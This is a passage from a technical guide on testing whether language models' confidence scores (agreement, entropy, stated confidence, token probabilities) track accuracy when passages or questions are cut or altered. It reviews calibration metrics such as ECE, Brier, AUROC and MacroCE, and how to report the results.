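In the first row, the entropy is 2 × 0.5 × log 2 = 0.69. In the second, "Friday" contributes −0.6 × log 0.6 = 0.31 and each of the other four answers contributes −0.1 × log 0.1 = 0.23, for a total of 1.23. The model is therefore more certain in the second row by agreement but less certain by entropy. The first row looks like a choice between two days mentioned in the passage, and the second looks like a guess that favors Friday.

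Entropy has to be converted to a probability before a tester can measure its calibration, unlike agreement, which is already between 0 and 1. With ten samples, entropy ranges from 0 to 2.30, and a value of 0.69 does not correspond to any particular probability of being right. A tester can still check whether entropy rises as accuracy falls without converting it.

If answers are longer than a word or two, counting exact matches treats "Washington" and "George Washington" as different answers and overstates the entropy. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping answers with the same meaning before calculating the entropy. A common rule is to group two answers if a separate language model classifies each as implying the other.

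### Cutting SQuAD passages

*LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (van Buuren, 2026) tests these two scores most directly. Van Buuren works on multiple imputation, a statistical method for analysing data with gaps. It fills in each gap several times with different plausible values, and the variation between the results shows how much uncertainty the gaps cause. By analogy, a language model's repeated answers should vary more when more of its input is missing.

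Van Buuren took 400 passages from SQuAD, with one question for each. Van Buuren gave OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini each question with the whole passage, with only the first 50%, 30% or 10% of the passage's characters, or with no passage. The model answered each question ten times at each of these five levels of context, in one to three words, for a total of 20,000 answers. Each answer came from a separate call at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words, and a setting of 0 removes most of the randomness.

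Accuracy and agreement both fell as the passages became shorter, but agreement fell much more slowly. The difference was largest in a subset of 148 questions that depended on the passage, where accuracy fell to 0.05 while agreement was still 0.52. Entropy rose steadily as the passages shrank.

The comparison makes agreement look a little worse than it should, because accuracy here is averaged over all ten answers, and the most common answer could be right more often than that. But the most common answer normally accounts for at least two of the ten samples, so it could have been right on at most about a quarter of these questions. Agreement was much too high by either measure of accuracy.

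Van Buuren chose the subset partly by entropy. A question qualified only if removing the passage lowered accuracy by at least 0.6, the entropy without the passage was at least 0.5, and the entropy with the full passage was at most 0.05. As expected, then, entropy behaved well on these questions. The result for agreement is more striking because the same rule had already removed the questions on which agreement would have looked worst. With ten samples, an entropy of at least 0.5 rules out agreement above 0.8.

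In the full set of 400, which had no such selection, entropy still predicted accuracy slightly better than agreement did. When the model saw half of each passage, entropy explained 24% of the variation in accuracy between questions and agreement explained 19%. With a tenth of the passage, the figures were 25% and 21%.

### The resolution ratio

Van Buuren also defines a measure of how much uncertainty a piece of context removes. If H₀ is the entropy of the answers without any context and H(C) is their entropy with context C, the resolution ratio is

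ρ(C) = max(0, H₀ − H(C)) / H₀

The ratio is set to 0 if H₀ is 0. A ratio of 1 means the context removed all the variation in the answers, and 0 means it removed none. The full passages had an average ratio of 0.81. Calculating the ratio requires samples with and without the context, but no answer key.

The ratio measures how much the answers converge, so it can be high even when they converge on a wrong answer. Suppose the second row of the table above came from a prompt with no passage, so H₀ = 1.23. The tester then adds only the sentence "Ada drafted the report on Monday", and the model answers "Monday" nine times and "Friday" once. The entropy falls to 0.33 and the ratio is 0.74, although nine of the ten answers are now wrong.

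A ratio of 0 is also ambiguous. When gpt-4o-mini was asked what "AFC" stands for without a passage, it consistently gave the name of the Asian football body. With a passage about the Super Bowl, it consistently gave the right answer, "American Football Conference". The passage changed every answer, but the entropy was 0 both times, and so was the ratio. A tester should also count how often the most common answer changes.

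The experiment cut passages and left every question intact, so it does not show how either score responds to a missing question. The same calculation would work for questions, with H₀ measured on the passage alone. Entropy might not rise as reliably, though, because a model given a passage with only one date may produce that date every time, even without the question. The experiment also used a single older model and always cut passages from the end.

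### Consistent wrong answers

Entropy can't detect an error the model makes every time. Van Buuren sorted the 400 questions by how the model behaved without the passage.

| Behaviour without the passage | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The same right answer every time | 54 | 13.5% |
| The same wrong answer every time | 41 | 10.2% |
| Varying answers | 175 | 43.8% |
| Other | 130 | 32.5% |

The model answered the questions in the first three rows correctly when it had the full passage. In the first two rows, agreement was 1 and entropy was about 0, yet the model answered 41 of those 95 questions incorrectly. The calibrated confidence for an agreement of 1 was therefore about 0.57.

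Other studies have found similar rates. According to *Semantic Energy* (2025), nearly half of the unanimous sets of answers in some datasets are wrong. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 99 trivia questions and drew three extra answers to each question. For four of DeepSeek Flash's nine wrong answers and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight, all three extra answers repeated the error. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of a common misconception. Semantic entropy ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one only 58% of the time, where chance is 50%.

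Sampling more answers helps little if a model consistently repeats a misconception. Temperature does matter, as *HACK* (2025) found more wrong answers with low semantic entropy at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. Testers should use the same temperature for the original and altered questions so that it can't cause a change in entropy. Some companies don't let users set the temperature. For example, Meyer and colleagues had to use the default for Sonnet 5.

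Refusals also make these scores harder to interpret. A model that says "I don't know" ten times has an agreement of 1 and an entropy of 0, the same as a model that repeats one answer ten times. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) warns that entropy becomes less useful as models learn to decline unanswerable questions, because honest refusals have low entropy, as confident factual answers do. Testers should count refusals separately before calculating either score.

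### Removing the correct option

In their medical test, Tahermazandarani and colleagues compared stated confidence with token-based confidence, which is the normalized probability of the letter the model chose. They replaced the right option with "Insufficient information", placed this replacement at random among the four options, and set the temperature to 0.

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Token-based confidence |
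|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 | 0.19 | 0.69 | Not available |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.16 | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.66 |

On the unchanged questions, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 0.78 and a stated confidence of 0.91. When the right option was missing, its accuracy fell by 0.40 but its confidence fell by only 0.05. Llama's stated confidence rose from 0.91 to 0.97 while its accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.16. GPT-5 chose "Insufficient information" less often than GPT-4o but was less confident when wrong. It gave a wrong answer with high stated confidence on 19% of questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4o and 83% for Llama.

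GPT-4o's stated and token-based scores were both about 0.5 above its accuracy. The researchers interpret the similarity of the two scores as a sign of relatively good calibration, but it shows only that both were overconfident by about the same amount. Mistral's token-based score was much closer to its accuracy than its stated score was, though still 0.42 too high.

Llama's token-based score of 0.28, apparently the best in the table, may be an artefact. The most probable of four options has a normalized probability of at least 0.25, so an average of 0.28 means either that the model gave the letters almost equal probabilities or that the probabilities were taken from the wrong place in its reply. The study reports token-based confidence only for the altered questions, so it can't show how far the score fell when the right option was removed.

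### Stated confidence when the information is unavailable

Stated confidence can also be too low when information is missing. In *ConfidenceBench*, 50 of the 200 questions are about something a model could not know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models usually stated 25% confidence on these questions, and that this was too low for the high-performing models.

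Their prompt probably contributed to this. It stated that 25 "means you are guessing randomly among the 4 options", so a model that recognised it was guessing could simply report 25. The scoring also counted any refusal as an answer with 25% confidence. But a guess among four options can be better than random. If a city paints most of its kiosks green, confidence in "green" should be above 25%, just as confidence on the exam question about Mina's sister should have been a third once "David" was ruled out. The models seem to have recognised that information was missing without estimating how much they could still infer from the options.

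Results for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the worst-calibrated of the fifteen models, suggest that this recognition depends on the kind of question. The model was slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions but severely overconfident when asked for specific words from well-known books, such as the fifth word of a chapter. Nearly all its stated confidences were near 25% or between 80% and 100%. This would make sense if it had learned that some questions look unanswerable and gave high confidence on all the others.

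*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) found a more gradual response. Nazzal wrote 45 short case descriptions of patients with memory problems and asked OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano whether the cause was more likely to be Alzheimer's disease or depression. Some descriptions left out useful information, such as test results or a relative's account, and others contained conflicting signs. The table gives the model's stated confidence and its accuracy for cases with moderately strong evidence.

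| Information | Alzheimer's: confidence | Alzheimer's: accuracy | Depression: confidence | Depression: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Some missing | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Conflicting | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

Confidence fell in both groups when information was missing. In the Alzheimer's cases, confidence fell by 0.16 and accuracy by 0.22, which is close to what a calibrated model would do. In the depression cases, accuracy didn't fall. The model tended to choose depression when the evidence was balanced, so it may have been right on those cases by default. Conflicting evidence caused the one serious failure, in which confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.28. For cases with no clear answer, confidence should have been about 0.5 but was between 0.64 and 0.71.

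Each figure comes from only nine replies, to three case descriptions in three prompt formats, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain. Still, the study is evidence that stated confidence can respond to missing information. This test varied the information about the patient, whereas Tahermazandarani and colleagues changed only the options.

### How a model produces its stated confidence

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced how Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, produces a confidence rating. They wanted to know whether the model computes its confidence when someone asks for it or already has while processing the answer. Their prompt contained a trivia question, the model's own answer, a line break, and a request for a confidence rating that ended in a colon. A language model calculates a list of numbers, called activations, for each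 token at each layer. The researchers could therefore change the activations at one token and see whether the rating changed.

In one experiment, researchers copied the activations at the line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The second question's confidence rating fell, although the question and its answer were unchanged. Copying from another high-confidence question had much less effect. The activations at the line break therefore contained information about confidence before the model had read any request for a rating.

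They then stopped the model from using particular earlier tokens. Blocking the final colon from using the question and the answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than in a control condition. Blocking it from using the line break changed about 21%. Blocking the line break from using the answer changed about 20%, and did so at earlier layers. The information seems to go from the answer to the line break and from there to the rating. Most ratings stayed the same in each case, so there are probably other routes too.

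The rating was also more than a summary of the token probabilities. Six measures based on them explained only 10% of its variation, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. However, the average token probability was slightly better than the stated rating at separating right from wrong answers.

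These results suggest that the model doesn't go back to the question when it rates its confidence. The rating can still reflect the question, because the activations at the answer tokens already contain information from it. But if a condition in the question had no influence while the model processed its answer, it probably has little influence on the rating either. Two other models, including one that reasons before answering, showed a similar pattern.

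### What else shifts the number

Models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with one of its four options as the answer, either in the model's own earlier message or in the user's message. When the same answer appeared in the model's message, average confidence was higher by 0.16 for P(True), 0.18 for a stated percentage, and 0.27 for a scale of words from "very low" to "very high". For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the differences were 0.08, 0.11 and 0.22.

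They recommend presenting the answer as the user's when asking a model for its confidence, which improved calibration in nearly all their tests. Part of the improvement comes from the experiment's design. The models rated all four options of each question, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong, and anything that lowers confidence will improve calibration on such a set. Even with this framing, the confidence a model gave to the four options added up to at least 135% on average. The experiment also did not test whether confidence falls when information is missing, as opposed to being lower across the board.

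Small changes in the request for confidence also affect the score. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for confidence again, once with different wording and once by asking for the probability that the answer was wrong. The score for an answer moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. If a single answer's confidence drops by 0.05 when a word is missing from the question, the drop is therefore too small to interpret. An average over many questions is more reliable, provided the request stays the same.

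Unrelated text in the prompt can also raise the confidence score. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), models gave the same partial solution higher confidence on average when the prompt contained additional context than when it contained only the problem. This is another reason to replace a passage with an irrelevant one of similar length rather than delete it.

### Choosing by type of access

A tester who can get only one text reply per question has to use verbalized confidence, which can still outperform agreement between samples. On the trivia questions of Meyer and colleagues, the confidence a model stated with its answer was higher for a random right answer than for a random wrong one about 95% of the time, compared with 77% to 79% for agreement with three extra samples. However, those questions had no information missing, and each model made fewer than ten mistakes. The tester should fix the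 wording of the request, avoid suggesting a number for guesses, and repeat part of the test with an equivalent request to see how much rewording alone changes the score.

If the budget allows about ten replies per question, agreement can serve as the confidence score, and entropy can show whether the answers spread out when information is missing. Asking for a stated confidence in the same replies is also worthwhile, since it adds almost no expense. The tester should then separately check what share of the unanimous answers is right, because they all have the same agreement and entropy.

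For multiple-choice questions, token probabilities are the best score when they are available. They come from a single run and give a value for every option, so the tester can see how much probability the old answer keeps after the question changes. For free-form answers, P(True) is less sensitive to wording than the sequence probability. A tester with full access to the model can also train a predictor like P(IK), but should test it on kinds of questions that were not in its training data.

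| Access | Main score | What to record with it |
|---|---|---|
| One text reply | Verbalized confidence | Its change under an equivalent request |
| Repeated text replies | Agreement | Entropy, refusals, and accuracy when answers are unanimous |
| Token probabilities | Option probability or P(True) | Total probability of the options before normalizing |
| The model itself | Any of these, or a trained P(IK) | Results on unfamiliar kinds of questions |

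Whatever access the tester has to the model, they should try the chosen score on a small set of original and altered questions before a large test. If accuracy falls from 0.9 on the original questions to 0.5 on the altered ones across fifty pairs, and the score stays at 0.9, a larger sample will only measure the same failure more precisely.

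## Measuring calibration so that ignored questions show up

The usual calibration measures reduce a set of answers to one number, and a model that ignores the question can do well on all of them. To expose such a model, a tester has to calculate each measure separately for original and altered questions, and for questions where a suspected shortcut works and questions where it fails.

### Four measures on the same 1,000 questions

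Suppose a model gives N answers. Let cᵢ be its confidence in answer i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For example, the model that always picks the longest option with confidence 0.8 has cᵢ = 0.8 for every answer, and it is right on 800 of the 1,000 original questions and 200 of the changed ones.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. The tester sorts the answers into bins, usually ten of equal width, and calculates

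ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and accuracy_b and confidence_b are averages within that bin. All the answers in the example have a confidence of 0.8, so they fall into one bin. ECE is |0.8 − 0.8| = 0 on the original questions and |0.2 − 0.8| = 0.6 on the changed ones. If the tester pools the two sets, accuracy is 0.5 and ECE is 0.3.

ECE does not measure whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and it misses errors that cancel within a bin. Suppose 50 answers have confidence 0.72 and accuracy 0.94, and another 50 have confidence 0.78 and accuracy 0.56. In a bin from 0.7 to 0.8, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so the gap is 0 even though each group is off by 0.22.

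The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, and it needs no bins:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

On the original questions, each right answer contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each wrong one 0.8² = 0.64, so the score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. On the changed questions it is 0.52. For a group of answers with the same confidence c and accuracy a, the score has two parts:

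Brier = (c − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first part is the squared calibration gap, and the second is the error that would remain if c were equal to a. In the example, the second part is 0.16 for both sets, so the whole increase of 0.36 comes from the gap. Because the score adds the two parts, very different models can have the same score. A model that is right 90% of the time but always reports 0.64 also has a Brier score of about 0.16.

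AUROC is the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half:

AUROC = (pairs where the right answer is higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

AUROC compares the confidence scores within pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Every pair in the example is tied, so AUROC is 0.5 on both sets. AUROC can't detect overconfidence because it depends only on the order of the scores, and would stay the same if the model halved all its confidences. Risk-coverage curves, which plot the error rate against the share of questions answered, have the same limitation.

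Si and colleagues proposed the macro-average calibration error (MacroCE), which gives right and wrong answers equal weight however many there are of each:

MacroCE = ½ × (mean of 1 − c over right answers + mean of c over wrong answers)

In the example, this is ½ × (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. Any constant confidence c gives 0.5, whatever the accuracy, because 1 − c and c add up to 1.

| Questions | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC | MacroCE |
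|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Changed | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both, pooled | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Changing the questions changes ECE and the Brier score but not AUROC or MacroCE. On the original questions, only AUROC and MacroCE give any sign of a problem, and a slightly better shortcut that still ignores the question would improve both. Suppose the model is more confident when the longest option is much longer than the others. It reports a confidence of 0.95 on 500 questions and 0.65 on the other 500, and its accuracy in each group matches its confidence. Overall accuracy is still 0.8 and ECE is still 0, but the Brier score falls to 0.14, AUROC rises to 0.73 and MacroCE falls to 0.43.

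### Splitting the questions by whether the shortcut works

A tester who suspects a particular shortcut can detect the problem with the original questions alone. In the example, the tester can separate the 800 questions whose longest option is right from the other 200.

| Original questions | Number | Accuracy | Confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest option is right | 800 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
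| Longest option is wrong | 200 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

The model is underconfident by 0.2 in the first group and overconfident by 0.8 in the second. The two gaps cancel overall because 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.2 × 0.8. A model that used the questions, ignored the length of the options and was right 80% of the time in both groups would have a gap of 0 in each. AUROC and MacroCE are undefined within these groups because each group contains only right or only wrong answers.

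The tester should assign the groups from the answer key, before looking at the model's answers. If the tester instead grouped answers by whether the model got them right, every model with a confidence below 1 would be underconfident on the correct ones. The two methods produce the same groups in the example only because the model always follows the shortcut.

A small gap of this kind isn't necessarily a fault. Someone who has read the question and is still unsure might reasonably choose based on the length of the options, and would then do worse where length misleads. The gaps grow as the model relies more on the cue. If the tester doesn't know which cue to look for, they can instead run the model on the answer choices alone and group the items by whether it got them right. These groups are less precise, because items a model can answer without the question may also be easier in general.

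### Low ECE from an uninformative score

Si and colleagues showed that a confidence score can have the best ECE even if it contains no information about individual answers. Their system searches Wikipedia for passages and extracts an answer. They trained it on Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries, and tested it on both that dataset and HotpotQA. One baseline gave every answer the same confidence, equal to the system's accuracy on a separate set of questions.

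| Confidence score | ECE, Natural Questions | MacroCE, Natural Questions | ECE, HotpotQA | MacroCE, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.304 | 0.445 | 0.444 | 0.462 |
| Same for every answer | 0.020 | 0.500 | 0.113 | 0.500 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.047 | 0.425 | 0.137 | 0.456 |
| Consistency of checkpoints | 0.331 | 0.317 | 0.413 | 0.390 |

The constant score had the lowest ECE on both datasets. Temperature scaling reduced ECE by more than two-thirds but barely changed MacroCE, so most of its benefit came from moving all the confidences closer to the overall accuracy.

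The last row is the researchers' own method, ConsCal. It uses five checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in training. The confidence is 1 if enough of them give the same answer as the final model, and 0 otherwise. In one case, the question was who sang "You'll Be A Woman Soon" in *Pulp Fiction*. According to the passage, the band Urge Overkill had covered Neil Diamond's song for the soundtrack. Two earlier checkpoints answered "Urge Overkill", but the final model answered "Neil Diamond", which would be a fair answer if the question had not mentioned the film. The uncorrected confidence was 0.93, temperature scaling lowered it to 0.58, and ConsCal set it to 0.

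In one experiment, 20 people judged whether the system's answers to 100 questions were right. Their F1 score, which here combines the share of right answers they accepted with the share of accepted answers that were right, was 0.46 without any confidence score, 0.54 with the temperature-scaled score and 0.58 with ConsCal. MacroCE therefore ranked the two methods in the same order as these results, while ECE ranked them in the opposite order. With only five people in each condition, though, the difference between 0.54 and 0.58 is weak evidence.

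ConsCal would not detect a shortcut that every checkpoint uses. If they all pick the longest option, they agree, and the confidence is 1 for every answer. In the example, the gap on the changed questions would grow from 0.6 to 0.8. The method also requires saved checkpoints, which users of commercial models don't have.

MacroCE also has a weakness. It changes linearly with confidence, so the best confidence to report for an answer is always 0 or 1. If the answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence is 1 when p is greater than the system's overall accuracy and 0 when p is smaller. A system that is right 35% of the time therefore gets the best MacroCE by reporting complete certainty in an answer that has a 40% chance of being right. The Brier score, by contrast, is lowest when confidence equals p. Si and colleagues acknowledge that some applications need middling confidence.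 Questions with missing information are an obvious example.

They also favour MacroCE because it stays stable when accuracy changes. When they resampled the answers to produce accuracies of 10%, 50% and 90%, ECE before any correction varied widely, while MacroCE hardly moved. This stability is useful for comparing scoring methods across easy and hard datasets. With altered questions, however, confidence should fall as accuracy falls, so MacroCE is a poor choice for detecting that it didn't.

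Real confidence scores can resemble the constant baseline. Xia and colleagues tested a score based on a model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each token influences the others. On SciQ, a set of science questions, its ECE averaged only 0.02 across the models, but its AUROC averaged 0.55, barely better than chance. Stated confidence had a worse ECE (0.15) but a better AUROC (0.64).

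### Does lower ECE go with more shortcut use?

Bihani and Rayz made the stronger claim that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts. They compared the ECE of five models with their reliance on shortcuts on eight text classification tasks. According to their summary, BERT and RoBERTa were better calibrated and used more shortcuts than DeBERTa and BART.

Their published figures allow a direct check of the claim. Five models form ten pairs on each task, or 80 pairs in total. If the claim is right, the model with the larger share of shortcut predictions in each pair will have the lower ECE.

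| Task | Pairs that fit the claim | Pairs that contradict it | Equal ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Emotion in tweets | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Hate speech | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Irony | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Question type (TREC) | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| News topic (AG News) | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 36 | 31 | 13 |

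The split between 36 and 31 is about what one would expect by chance. CoLA fits the claim well, but on TREC, BERT had both the largest share of shortcut predictions (97%) and by far the highest ECE (0.39). The averages don't support the summary either. Of the five models, RoBERTa had the lowest average ECE (0.17) and DeBERTa the highest (0.21), but DeBERTa made more shortcut predictions (83%) than RoBERTa (80%).

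Part of the disagreement comes from the measure Bihani and Rayz used. They compared ECE with a ratio, the model's F1 score divided by its share of shortcut predictions, and read a low ratio as a sign of heavy reliance on shortcuts. But the ratio also falls when a model is inaccurate. On irony, BERT and BART both made about 72% of their predictions with shortcuts, but BERT's ratio was 0.55 and BART's was 0.83 because BERT was much less accurate.

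The count of shortcuts also includes both reasonable cues, such as the word "awesome" in a positive review, and clearer faults. For example, one model classified a story about relations between the United States and "oil-rich" Venezuela as business instead of world news, apparently because of the word "oil".

The results do support the weaker conclusion that ECE depended on whether the shortcuts worked on the test set, as it does in the 1,000-question example, and not on how often the models used them. On AG News, the five models made 92% to 97% of their predictions with shortcuts, and all had an ECE of 0.01. On hate speech, they made 92% to 95% of their predictions with shortcuts, but ECE was between 0.36 and 0.48. Bihani and Rayz explain that the shortcuts usually gave the right label on AG News and more often gave a wrong one on hate speech.

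### Tests where word overlap misleads

HANS, a natural language inference test from 2019, is designed to allow this kind of split. The second sentence of each pair contains only words from the first, but it follows from the first in only half the pairs. For example, "The actor encouraged the lawyer" doesn't follow from "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer". A model that relies on word overlap will treat every pair as a match, so it will be right on the half where the second sentence follows and wrong on the other half.

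In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested eight language models from 2023 on HANS as part of their Shortcut Suite, which covers six kinds of shortcut. One small model, ChatGLM3-6B, behaved exactly like the model that always picks the longest option. When the prompt contained solved examples, it was right on 100% of the pairs where the second sentence follows from the first and on 0% of the others. If it had reported the same confidence c on every pair, it would have been underconfident by 1 − c on the half it got right and overconfident by c on the half it got wrong.

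The researchers also asked the models to reason step by step and state their confidence as a percentage. The models rarely stated a confidence below 60%, and they were more overconfident on the shortcut datasets than on ordinary inference questions. On pairs such as "Unless the president saw the professor, the student waited" and "The student waited", GPT-3.5 was right 79% of the time when the second sentence followed from the first and 35% of the time when it didn't. Even 60% confidence would have been 25 points too high in the latter case.

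Yuan and colleagues interpret the wider gap as heightened confidence in the shortcuts. A simpler explanation may be that a model's confidence stays near 80% or 90% on everything, so the gap widens whenever accuracy falls. These models are now old, and the lower limit near 60% may be partly due to the wording of the request.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) audits five newer "decision models", which are language models adapted to return a probability for each option in a single pass, without writing any text. Companies use them for quick tasks such as routing messages. For comparison, Delaunay also tested Gemma 4, a general-purpose Google model, both by reading the probabilities of the option letters and by asking the model to state probabilities in a structured reply. The table compares results on ordinary inference questions with results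 on HANS. Each figure is based on 300 items, or 150 for Clef 27B and for Gemma's stated probabilities.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary | ECE, ordinary | Accuracy, HANS | ECE, HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tev1 (0.8B) | 0.863 | 0.037 | 0.663 | 0.213 |
| Tev1 (4B) | 0.933 | 0.029 | 0.933 | 0.030 |
| Nimble (9B) | 0.937 | 0.024 | 0.893 | 0.087 |
| Clef-Flash (9B) | 0.883 | 0.069 | 0.923 | 0.075 |
| Clef (27B) | 0.927 | 0.049 | 0.940 | 0.032 |
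| Gemma 4 (8B), letter probabilities | 0.687 | 0.286 | 0.810 | 0.144 |
| Gemma 4 (8B), stated probabilities | 0.853 | 0.045 | 0.540 | 0.378 |

The four larger decision models stayed accurate and fairly well calibrated on HANS. The smallest did not, and neither did Gemma when it stated its probabilities. Both had seemed well calibrated on the ordinary questions, with an ECE below 0.05. Calibration also depends on the scoring method as well as the model, since Gemma had the worst ECE in the table on ordinary questions with one method and on HANS with the other.

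The smallest model's average confidence on HANS was 0.876, which is 0.213 above its accuracy. Because this gap equals its ECE, the model was overconfident in practically every bin. Delaunay reports that its errors were concentrated in pairs where the second sentence doesn't follow. If all the errors were in those pairs, which make up half the test, accuracy on that half would be about 0.33. If average confidence were also the same in both halves, the model would be overconfident by 0.55 on that half and underconfident by 0.12 on the other. The ECE of 0.213 for the whole test therefore understates the model's miscalibration on the pairs designed to mislead it.

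Delaunay also changed the surface of the questions, for instance by misspelling words. When 20% of the content words in the ordinary questions contained a typing error, the smallest model's accuracy fell by 0.10, but its ECE rose by only 0.03. The largest increase in ECE from typing errors was 0.07, on HANS, whereas moving from ordinary questions to HANS raised ECE by 0.18. Shortcut failures therefore damaged this model's calibration more than typing errors did.

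Delaunay extends this finding to models of every size, which goes too far. The detailed changes in ECE are for the smallest model. The 4B version of Tev1 had almost the same ECE on HANS as on ordinary questions, so it had no shortcut failure to compare with the typing errors.

### Confidence under changes of wording

None of the four measures requires the tester to compare two versions of the same question. Xia and colleagues introduced three of them, which compare confidence scores directly and need no answer key. Robustness is 1 minus the average standard deviation of confidence when the instruction changes but the answer keeps its meaning. Stability is the same calculation for differently worded answers with the same meaning. Sensitivity measures how much more confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning.

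In their simulation, the score that did not depend on the answer did well on the existing measures, with a Brier score of 0.17. It had perfect stability but a sensitivity of 0.

The real scores showed a similar pattern. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, all ten methods had a robustness of at least 0.92. Sensitivity was 0.25 for P(True), 0.07 for stated confidence, and 0 for P(IK), which depends only on the question. P(IK) still had the best average rank across all six measures, so a method can rank well overall while failing completely on one measure.

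A change in meaning matters most when it turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. For P(True), sensitivity was 0.35 in such cases and 0.23 when both answers were right or both were wrong. For stated confidence, sensitivity barely differed, at 0.09 and 0.08.

The study changed only the instructions, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question", and kept the questions the same. A model's confidence should be robust to such changes, but the same steadiness would be a fault if the question's meaning had changed. A high robustness score therefore isn't evidence that the model's confidence depends on the question.

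To test whether confidence depends on the question, the tester keeps the answer fixed, varies the question, and measures how much the confidence changes. For the passage about Ada and Ben, P(True) for "Friday" should be high after "When was the report reviewed?" and low after "When was it drafted?" If it is high both times, the score depends on the passage and the answer but not on the question.

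### Reporting the results

A report should give separate results for each type of alteration, because a pooled figure depends on how many questions of each type the tester included. At a minimum, it should have separate rows for the original questions, edits that keep the answer, edits that change it, and edits that make it impossible to determine. Each row should include the number of questions, accuracy, average confidence, ECE, Brier score and AUROC. If the tester suspects a shortcut, the report should also split the original questions by whether the shortcut gives the right answer.

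The most direct evidence comes from comparing each altered question with its original. If c′ and y′ are the confidence and correctness on the altered version, the tester calculates

change in confidence = mean of (c′ − c)

change in accuracy = mean of (y′ − y)

Subtracting the second from the first gives the growth in overconfidence, which is 0 for a model calibrated on both versions. GPT-5's results on the medical questions described earlier show how much the type of alteration matters.

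| Model and alteration | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Growth in overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest-option model, changed questions | −0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5, strongest warning added | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5, right option replaced | −0.64 | −0.12 | 0.52 |

Matching averages are not sufficient, because a model might recognize altered questions by their style and lower its confidence on all of them by the same amount, including those it still answers correctly. To check for this, the tester can compare pairs where the answer went from right to wrong with pairs where it stayed right. Confidence should fall further on the pairs where the answer became wrong.

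A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each bin against its average confidence, so a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The longest-option model has a single point, which is on the diagonal for the original questions and 0.6 below it for the changed ones. Diagrams can show differences that are not visible in ECE. Bihani and Rayz found that DeBERTa had an F1 score of about 94 or 95 and an ECE of at most 0.03 on both TREC and AG News, but on TREC many of its predictions were underconfident.

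The diagram should also show how many answers are in each bin, because without counts a large gap looks alarming even if the bin holds few answers. In Delaunay's audit, the smallest model had an ECE of 0.037 on ordinary questions but a gap of 0.473 in its worst bin. That bin can have held at most about 8% of the answers, or the ECE would have been higher.

The choice of bins affects ECE, so a report should state it. Some bins of equal width can be nearly empty. Bins with equal numbers of answers avoid that but may cover a wide range of confidence. Si and colleagues found little difference between the two methods. In Delaunay's results for the smallest model, the two methods gave ECEs within 0.006 of each other in five of six comparisons, but 0.018 and 0.034 in the sixth. Stated confidences often take only a few values, such as 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95, in which case each value can be its own bin.

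The Brier score and "confidence" also need defining. Some researchers, including Delaunay, sum the Brier score over all the options, which doubles it for a question with two options. A field called "confidence" is not always a probability. Four of the decision models calculate theirs from how concentrated the option probabilities are. For probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, they return a confidence of 0.632, and a tester who calculated ECE from that number would conclude that the model was far less confident than it was.

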